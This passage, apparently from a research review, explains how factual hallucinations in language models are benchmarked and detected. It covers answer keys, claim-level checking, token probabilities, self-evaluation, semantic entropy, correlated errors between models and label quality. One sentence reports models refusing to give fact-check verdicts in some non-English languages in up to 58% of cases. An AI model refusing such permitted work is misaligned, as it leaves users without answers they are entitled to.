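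Scores from the two versions can't be compared because the questions changed. On the first version, in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on v1.1, so an easier test doesn't explain the rise from 4.8 to 54, but the size of the rise doesn't measure how much models improved.

The grader can also affect the results. Under the marking instructions that Jackson and colleagues published for the first version, "100.2 million" is correct when the key is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the key is 28. A partly correct answer lowers the hallucination rate as much as an abstention does.

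### Long answers, one claim at a time

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong against a key. FActScore, from 2023, and LongFact, from 2024, established the usual solution, which is to split the text into small claims and check each one separately. Bang and colleagues do this in part of HalluLens. Their example sentence says that the Empress of Japan's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design but smaller, on a white background, in a square shape. A model splits this into three claims, about the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape. It leaves out the claim that the design is smaller, so nobody checks it.

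The share of claims that are true is a poor score by itself, since a model could do well by writing very little. HalluLens therefore also counts how many true claims an answer contains, up to a target of 32. An answer with five claims, all true, gets 100% on the first measure but 5/32, or 16%, on the second.

Bang and colleagues check the claims against Wikipedia, while LongFact uses web search. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the results, and repeats this up to five times before deciding whether they support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that the search service returns only short extracts of web pages, so a true claim can fail because the evidence is in a table or footnote that the extract omits. They also argue that existing tests have become too easy. The GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact even without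 search. With search, GPT-5 answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the limit if about 3% of the answer key is faulty.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. The judge, a version of GPT-5-mini, looks up each cited source and reads its full text, even if it is a PDF. A claim counts as a hallucination if the judge can't find the source or the source doesn't support the claim. In one case, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time.

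For programming, the judge instead marks a whole response as a hallucination if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist. The paper gives these hallucination rates:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, from memory | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
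| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and reduced it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what was in their source.

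HalluHard measures whether a reader could verify an answer from its citations, which is a stricter test than whether the answer is true. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and without search the model has to recall both the fact and a source that states it. The result for Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote from memory was false. The judge also misses falsehoods that the model states without a citation, because it only examines claims that come with one.

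The judge is fairly reliable. On more than 120 claims about research papers, its verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched the human verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for LongFact's method. The two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and needed about ten hours for ten responses. An error rate of a few per cent would be hard to measure with this judge, but its mistakes can't explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

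HalluHard also measures how errors develop over a conversation, which single questions can't show. In conversations that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later answers, and models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers, which were still in the conversation.

### What an answer key leaves out

The rules that make an answer key reliable also determine which kinds of falsehood a benchmark can detect. SimpleQA and FACTS exclude facts that change, so neither tests whether a model names a former office-holder as the current one. AA-Omniscience favours recent facts, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this disadvantages models with older training data.

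These benchmarks also exclude disputed facts. Reviewers of the FACTS questions had to mark an answer inaccurate if they found both supporting and contradicting information online, and Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources disagreed. This is reasonable for a test with one right answer per question, but it means the benchmarks don't measure another kind of error, in which a model presents one side of a dispute as settled.

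From the questions that remain, builders deliberately select ones that models get wrong. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly, and the builder keeps the 50 it got wrong and 50 of the others. The model will score 50% on the benchmark, although it gets only 5% of everyday questions wrong. A difficult test is better at separating strong models, but its error rates are a poor estimate of how often a user will meet a falsehood.

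The way questions are selected can also distort the ranking. Haas and colleagues chose hard questions partly by looking for ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the resulting set than on the original. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Cleaning the answer key and rebalancing the topics may have contributed, but this is the pattern one would expect if the filter had selected questions particularly hard for GPT-4o and the Claude models.

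Obscure facts are the hardest to include because an answer key needs sources that the builder can find and trust. FACTS requires a Wikipedia page. SimpleQA requires two websites, and Haas and colleagues removed about 800 questions because publishers had restricted how AI companies may use the source pages. Questions about invented things are an imperfect substitute, since a model can pass a test on nonexistent bookshops and still invent details about a small real one. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked about made-up artworks and research papers, and about real ones that few people know. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and struggled more with the real ones, perhaps because the training text mentions obscure real items just often enough to encourage a guess.

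## How factuality is estimated without a reference

Reference-free measures estimate whether a statement is true without consulting any source outside the models. Researchers developed them for questions that no answer key covers. Testing them still requires questions with known answers, so any claim about how well they work on other questions is an extrapolation.

### Checking a claim with and without its source

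When a model answers from a source text, a checker can compare the answer with the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much worse a checker performs without the source. In one example, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey on their home. The system found three passages but replied that it couldn't work out the cost from them. A language model acting as judge was given only this reply and found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

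Kumar and colleagues then gave three judges a large set of labelled claims, with and without the source texts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge didn't make up the difference, although prices varied more than tenfold. With a source and enough labelled examples, even a small judge can do very well. In *SIRIN* (2026), a trained judge with 4 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.918–0.935 on answers written from supplied material.

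In the standard benchmark set-up, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes, a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. Without a source text or a reference answer, the judge has only the question, the answer and its parametric memory. Kumar and colleagues' judge could not have used its memory to determine what three particular passages contained. Memory can help a judge check a claim about the world, however, because the judge may have learned the relevant fact in training.

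### Token probability

The measure that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model produced while writing its answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentions Messi should give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many occupations are plausible, so whichever one the model writes is likely to have a low probability.

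For a sentence of J tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_J, they computed two scores:

average = −(1/J) × (log p₁ + … + log p_J)

maximum = the largest value of −log p_j

The average negative log-probability of a text's tokens is the logarithm of *perplexity*, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The maximum depends only on the least likely token. Suppose one sentence has four tokens with a probability of 0.9 and a fifth, a date, with 0.05, while another has five tokens with a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the averages are almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.69. The maximum is 3.0 for the first sentence and 0.69 for the second, so it picks out the doubtful date.

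These scores need no extra text from the model, but the provider has to disclose the probabilities. Manakul and colleagues tried using another model's probabilities instead. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labeled the 1,908 sentences. Of these, 73% contained something false, so guessing would score 0.73 on their measure of detection, the area under the precision–recall curve. The maximum score reached 0.875 with GPT-3's own probabilities but only 0.740 with LLaMA-30B's.

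The method assumes that a low probability reflects missing knowledge. It can also reflect a choice between wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

### Asking the model about its own answer

A model can also assess an answer after writing it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, then put it in a new prompt that asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model gave to "A" as a score, called P(True). The method requires one more short prompt and rests on the assumption that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one.

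The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters. Answers that it gave a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped further on short-answer tasks. In the paper's example, the question is who the third US president was, and the model has to judge the answer James Monroe after seeing samples that include Thomas Jefferson twice.

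However, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 unless the prompt contained worked examples. Labeling those examples as true or false requires an answer key. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. The resulting score, called P(IK) for "I know", had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On a story completion test, it reached only 0.606 after training on trivia alone, but 0.853 after training on several tasks that included story completion. Like a probe, P(IK) needs an answer key only during training.

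The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number, which works with any chatbot. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that how reliable these statements are depends strongly on how the prompt is written and how the figure is extracted.

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested whether asking a model a single question is enough to detect a false sentence. They had a model paraphrase true sentences and then change one word in each to make it false, such as "Scottish" to "Irish" in a sentence about the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey. They then asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when told to think step by step. GPT-4 Turbo did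 about the same, and Llama 3.1 70B improved from 52.4% to 68.5%.

Thinking also made GPT-3.5 Turbo flag more of the true sentences, with the published precision figures implying a rise from about 4% to 11%. Part of the gain may therefore come from a greater tendency to flag any sentence. With thinking, the model caught over 80% of falsehoods about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. Detection was also better for more popular subjects, as expected if it depends on what the model has learned.

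Most of these falsehoods were also errors the model wouldn't have made itself. When Kadotani and colleagues removed the changed word and had the model fill the gap, it chose the same false word 3.17% of the time, where chance would give 0.8%.

### Agreement among repeated samples

DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai reveal a problem that no single one of them does. SelfCheckGPT, the method Manakul and colleagues proposed, turns this observation into a score for each sentence of a longer text:

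1. The model writes a main response with little or no randomness.
2. It answers the same prompt N more times with normal randomness. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
3. A checker compares each sentence of the main response with each of the N samples.
4. The sentence's score is the average inconsistency, from 0 if every sample supports it to 1 if none does.

If 14 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, its score is 0.7. The method assumes that samples will be consistent on facts the model has learned and vary on claims it is making up.

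Manakul and colleagues tried five checkers. The most accurate, a language model asked whether the sample supported the sentence, scored 0.934 at detecting false sentences, compared with 0.875 for the best token-probability method. A smaller model trained to detect contradictions scored 0.925 with less computation. Even a crude checker that looked for the word occurring least often across the samples scored 0.856.

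Replacing the 20 samples with a real Wikipedia paragraph about the subject hardly changed the score for finding false sentences, which went from 0.934 to 0.936. But this test was easy, because 73% of the sentences were false. The real paragraph did better than the samples on a harder test, which was to find the completely false sentences in passages that weren't invented throughout. It scored 0.653 and the samples scored 0.532, where guessing would score 0.297.

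The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one passage with a language model took 20 extra passages and about 160 further prompts. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Sampling can also be made faster, because responses to the same question tend to begin with the same words. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reused the computation for these shared beginnings in *Decoding Memories*, which made generation up to three times as fast without reducing the AUROC.

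For short answers, a system can use agreement between samples directly to decide whether to abstain. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a system that returns its main answer if at least half of the extra samples name the same person, place or thing, and otherwise abstains. The prompt for the model that compares the answers includes the instruction "Ignore factual correctness entirely," so the rule measures only whether the answers are consistent.

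### Semantic entropy worked by hand

SelfCheckGPT scores a particular sentence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead score a question by how widely the meanings of the model's answers vary. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model can judge.
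3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

In the simplest version, the probability p of each group is its share of the answers, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for Kalai's birthday. Six answers mean 15 June, whether they say "15-06" or "June 15th". Three mean 3 July and one means 1 January. The three groups contribute:

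- 15 June: −0.6 × ln 0.6 = 0.31
- 3 July: −0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.36
- 1 January: −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.23

The entropy is about 0.90 nats. Ten different dates would give ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten answers were 15 June, the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0, even though all ten would be wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Ten correct answers would also give 0.

The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If 3 July were the right date, the score would still be 0.90, so the score can be used to identify risky questions but not to choose between answers. The number of samples also limits how finely the method can rank questions. With five answers, there are only seven possible combinations of group sizes, so many questions will have the same score.

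Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that weights answers by their token probabilities, which performed about the same. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions and one of arithmetic problems, all without source texts. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

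Grouping answers by meaning causes some mistakes. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly flagged the question.

A biography contains many facts, and a model may include different ones each time it writes one, so whole biographies can't be sorted this way. For GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and they scored each claim by the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

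*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three older models and four sets of questions, again with ten samples. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC between 0.750 and 0.774. The paper's own method, which measures how much the activations vary between samples, improved on this by less than 0.01 in every model.

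### A second model as judge

All of these scores depend on one model, and better ways of comparing its answers with each other seem to offer little further gain. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors as well as possible from the agreement between samples. The best existing methods performed almost as well, so they already used nearly all the information in that agreement.

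Xue and colleagues therefore added a second model. Both models answer the question several times, and the cross-model score is the average disagreement between the first model's answers and the second's. If all ten of the first model's answers are "15 June" but only two of the second model's ten answers agree, the first model's disagreement with itself is 0 and the cross-model disagreement is 0.8. Combining the two kinds of disagreement improved detection, in some cases even when the second model was the weaker one. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, because two models that learned the same myth would agree on it.

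To save money, Xue and colleagues also designed a version that consults the second model only in doubtful cases. It accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree closely, rejects it if they disagree strongly, and checks the rest against the second model. But this version loses the second model's advantage in the birthday example, because ten identical answers pass the first stage and are never checked against the second model.

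A developer can instead ask a second model, the judge, for a verdict on the answer, which takes only one prompt. The verdict depends on the judge's own memory and how readily it rejects unfamiliar claims. A system that acts on such verdicts can end up with worse answers than it started with. Kumar and colleagues found this when they had a system revise its answers to questions using feedback from a judge that lacked the source.

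### Fact checking from memory

Repeated sampling requires the prompt that produced a statement, and that prompt isn't available for a sentence found on a website. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in which the checker receives a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and estimates the probability that it is true. The checker has no access to search and no information about who or what wrote the claim.

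They compared 18 methods on nine datasets, which included claims by people and by models, claims about obscure subjects, and claims in 25 languages. The AUROC figures are averages across the datasets and, except for GPT-4.1, across three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average entropy of the tokens | 0.614 |
| Perplexity | 0.675 |
| Probability of the whole claim | 0.688 |
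| Verdict stated after step-by-step thinking | 0.720 |
| INTRA, a classifier trained on activations | 0.733 |
| Stated verdict with web search results | 0.775 |
| Stated verdict by GPT-4.1, without search | 0.840 |

GPT-4.1 checked claims better from memory than the small models did with five search results per claim. A checker's stored knowledge can therefore matter more than access to search, at least when the search results are short extracts.

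Vazhentsev and colleagues propose INTRA, a method that uses the activations in the model's middle layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the search-based method's AUROC of 0.777 in about a twentieth of the computing time. The classifier was trained on labelled claims about one set of facts, so its results on the other datasets are the better test of whether it generalises.

Token probabilities failed on the most obscure subjects, where a checker would be especially useful. The models' stated verdicts worked comparatively well on those subjects, but in some non-English languages the models refused to give one, or responded similarly, in up to 58% of cases.

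### The same tests for every method

AUROC figures from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different models, prompts and questions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 methods on the same responses from four models. They used five samples per question and had GPT-4o-mini label each response with the help of reference answers. On question answering, the average AUROC figures were:

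| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction checker | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

Of these five methods, perplexity worked best for both Llama models, and asking whether the answer was true worked best for both Qwen models. Semantic entropy scored far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different models, questions and numbers of samples, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The averages are also an imperfect guide to how well the methods work on answers from memory, because four of the eight question sets supply a passage and two are multiple choice.

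The table also gives little support for using extra compute to generate repeated samples. Perplexity uses only the original response, yet it beat both sampling methods in all four models. Li and colleagues found that methods requiring little compute often did about as well as sampling on question answering, while sampling was more competitive on reasoning and programming.

Other single-pass methods use a classifier trained on the model's activations. One from 2023 had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.810 on the same questions. Another, *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), combines signals from several layers of Llama-3-8B. It reached 0.755 on TruthfulQA, 9.4 points higher than a classifier that read one fixed layer.

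Sampling works best on errors that change from one attempt to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations. For example, a model may sometimes name the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. Semantic entropy can detect confabulations without labelled examples, so it can be used on a new subject without further training. Classifiers trained on activations can in principle detect other kinds of error too, but semantic entropy did better in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, who infer that confabulations made up a large share of the errors.

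They also say the method isn't designed for cases where a model is consistently wrong. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* by Alansari and Luqman (2025) describes the same weakness in uncertainty-based methods generally. When Kim and colleagues compared several such methods, the scores were higher for questions where the model had expressed doubt than for those it got confidently wrong.

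## Why measures without a reference miss confident errors

Reference-free measures score an answer either by how sure a model is of it or by whether other models agree with it. They work because true answers tend to score higher on both. But a model can also be sure of a falsehood, and other models can make the same error.

Suppose most of the web pages in a training corpus repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model has learned it as firmly as the capital of France. The model gives each token of the false answer a high probability, so perplexity is low. Twenty sampled answers all have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero. If someone asks the model whether its answer is true, it draws on the same memory and says yes. A second model trained on the same pages also accepts the answer, as does a judge without a search tool. Leading models may well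 get this myth right, because many pages debunk it, but the argument applies to any falsehood that the training text repeats much more often than it corrects.

Direct tests of this argument are rare. The closest is *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a small re-test of six detection methods on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions, 50 of them from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The best method, in which the model rated its own claims, had an AUROC of 0.688, while agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, was slightly higher overall for correct answers than for false ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Cherif suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong.

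The results for each set of questions don't support that explanation. Cherif reversed the semantic entropy scores before reporting most results. Without the reversal, semantic entropy worked slightly in the intended direction on TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should matter most, with an AUROC of about 0.55. It went furthest in the wrong direction, at 0.30, on multiple-choice science questions, where the four models made only five errors in 200 responses. The overall figures also combine sets with error rates from 2.5% to 93%, so a method can score well partly because its scores differ between sets. The experiment used too few questions and models that were too small to show how often a myth passes a consistency check.

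### Models that share the same mistakes

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on public collections of test results and found that two models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. Using a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

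More accurate models shared more of their errors. A stronger judge makes fewer factual errors, but its remaining errors are more likely to match those of another strong model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but identifying it required an answer key.

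Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem because they offer few ways to be wrong. If two models chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time, whereas two models guessing a person's birthday would almost never match. The 87% match rate is still far above the third expected by chance.

Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model also gets 60 of them wrong. If the two rarely give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers exposes nearly all 100 errors. If they give the same wrong answer to 87% of those 60 questions, the comparison misses 52 of the 100 errors.

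### Errors that rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues argue that many hallucination researchers have not separated confident errors from expressed doubt. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted output unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted output that contradicts itself. Only 23% used one of the first two definitions and also distinguished hallucination from uncertainty.

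They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen said it matters whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. Yet of the 31 papers that Kim and colleagues examined further, 14 concluded that models needed new knowledge, and most of those 14 hadn't tested whether rewording the question would correct the error.

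To test this themselves, they wrote 30 rewordings of each question that added no hints. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered them under several instructions and five sampling settings, and the researchers sorted the questions that a model had originally got wrong into three groups:

- *Correctable errors*, which the model got right under at least one of these conditions. Kim and colleagues call them semantic illusions.
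- *Uncorrected errors*, where the model was never right and never expressed doubt. They call these confabulations.
- *Expressed uncertainty*, where the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, to mean errors that change from one attempt to the next. If a model gives a different wrong birthday each time, its errors could fit both definitions. The uncorrected errors are therefore a mixture of guesses and firmly learned falsehoods, and repeated sampling can expose only the guesses.

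About ten rewordings were enough to reproduce most of the labels. The rewordings didn't make the right answer more probable on average, so they don't seem to have revealed it. However, for a typical correctable error, the model answered correctly under only 13–17% of the rewordings, and a single lucky guess was enough for the label. A model that guessed birthdays at random would get the right one at least once in 30 attempts about 8% of the time.

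When every instruction was only to answer the question, 62% of the errors were correctable, 36% were uncorrected, and in 2% the model expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The share of uncorrected errors fell to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The model would therefore express doubt, if invited to, about most of the errors that no rewording had corrected.

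The researchers then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. Seven of the detectors rely on uncertainty. Their average results were:

| | Uncorrected errors | Correctable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, no invitation to express doubt | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
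| Hallucination score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error. With the invitation, they missed 50% of the errors that the model never corrected or doubted. These differences are small compared with the variation between detectors, whose miss rates had standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. The 50% figure also comes from only 4% of the errors.

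Kim and colleagues don't consider expressed uncertainty to be hallucination, so they count it as a failure when a detector gives it a high score. But the detectors dealt only with the original question. If the model answered that question with a confident falsehood and expressed doubt only under another instruction, a detector was right to flag the answer. The results are therefore good evidence that these detectors respond to doubt, but weaker evidence that they flag answers they shouldn't.

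The groups differed more clearly in how easy the errors were to correct. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the correctable errors they detected, but only 2–4% of the uncorrected ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the uncorrected ones. Among the uncertainty signals, doubt expressed in the model's wording was the worst at detecting uncorrected errors, and signals from inside the model were the best. Each comparison rests on only a few methods.

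### What weak discrimination costs

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Abstaining often enough to cut errors from 25% to 5% also removed 52% of the right answers. If the 5% is a share of all 25,000 questions, users receive 9,000 right answers and 1,250 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers they receive are still wrong.

A simple approximation shows where such losses come from. Suppose the confidence scores of right answers and of wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for right answers centred higher. In units of their standard deviation, the distance between the two centres is

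d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. To go from 25% errors to 5%, the model has to withhold four fifths of its wrong answers, which puts the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. The share of right answers below the same threshold is

share lost = Φ(0.84 − d)

This comes close to the simulated losses:

| AUROC | Right answers lost, bell curves | Right answers lost, simulation |
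|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.79 | 38% | Not given |
| 0.85 | 27% | About 28% |
| 0.95 | 7% | Under 5% |

Yona and colleagues found no method that scored near 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge. Most values in the studies they reviewed lay between 0.70 and 0.85. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68–0.72 on biographies.

A model that makes fewer errors to begin with has to withhold fewer right answers to reach a given error rate. With 10% errors instead of 25%, it has to withhold only half of its wrong answers to reach 5%. At an AUROC of 0.71, it would also withhold about 22% of its right answers under the bell-curve approximation. A model can therefore become more reliable by learning more facts, even if it gets no better at recognising its errors. Yona and colleagues think most progress on factual questions has come this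 way.

They recommend that researchers who claim to have reduced hallucinations plot the whole trade-off between wrong answers given and right answers withheld. Otherwise, a model that simply abstains more often can look like an improvement. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but also fewer right ones. The totals don't show how many right answers Gemini 4 Carbon withheld, so we can't tell from them whether it escaped the trade-off.

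### Testing a detector requires true labels

Even if a measure needs no reference in use, computing its AUROC requires labels showing which answers were right. Researchers often generate these labels automatically, and bad labels can make the measure look better than it is.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined hallucination labels based on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, then takes the harmonic mean of the fractions of each text that this sequence makes up. A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its score is below 0.3.

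If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the shared word makes up all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. The score is 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer a hallucination. If the reference is "15 June 1962" and the model writes "15 June 1961", two of the three words match. The score is 0.67, so the rule accepts the wrong date.

Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 answers, deliberately including many difficult cases on which ROUGE-L and a language-model judge disagreed. The annotators considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judge labelled hallucinations.

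The researchers then scored the same detectors with both kinds of label. On one set of questions answered by Mistral-7B, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's. They call this a drop of 45.9%, but they calculated it relative to the lower score, and the drop from the original score is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less on the same set, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly with the judge's labels, so poor labels don't always inflate a detector's score.

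Answer length may explain much of the inflation. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, and several detectors also give them higher hallucination scores, so the two can agree without either detecting a falsehood. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, however, so a detector that doesn't clearly outperform length may measure little about factual accuracy. When the judge labelled the answers and the prompt included worked examples, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

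Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as hallucinations, even with the better labels. Flagging "I don't know" therefore counts as a correct detection, although that answer contains no false statement. This is the mixing of doubt and error that Kim and colleagues criticise.

The way researchers build a test set can also give away the labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six test sets, four of which put both a right and a false answer in the prompt. On one of those four, a simple comparison of the two answers' wording, which used no language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98.

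In the other two sets, models had answered freely, and methods that need no labels performed close to chance. On one of these sets, two classifiers trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91. On the other, all the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but that set tests faithfulness to supplied passages, so those scores are weak evidence about answers from memory. These results are worse than those of Li and colleagues, who found that perplexity did clearly better than chance. The two studies used different questions and labels, so it isn't clear that the methods themselves caused the poorer results.

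### When detection is impossible from correct examples alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied what a detector could learn in principle. They adapted Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, in which an adversary chooses a language from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. In their version, the language K is the set of all true statements, and the adversary also chooses G, the set of statements a language model can produce.

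The detector can check whether any particular statement is in G. After each example, it must decide whether the model hallucinates, meaning G contains at least one statement outside K. It succeeds if all its answers are correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed on a list of candidates if and only if some algorithm can always identify K from the same examples, which is impossible for most lists.

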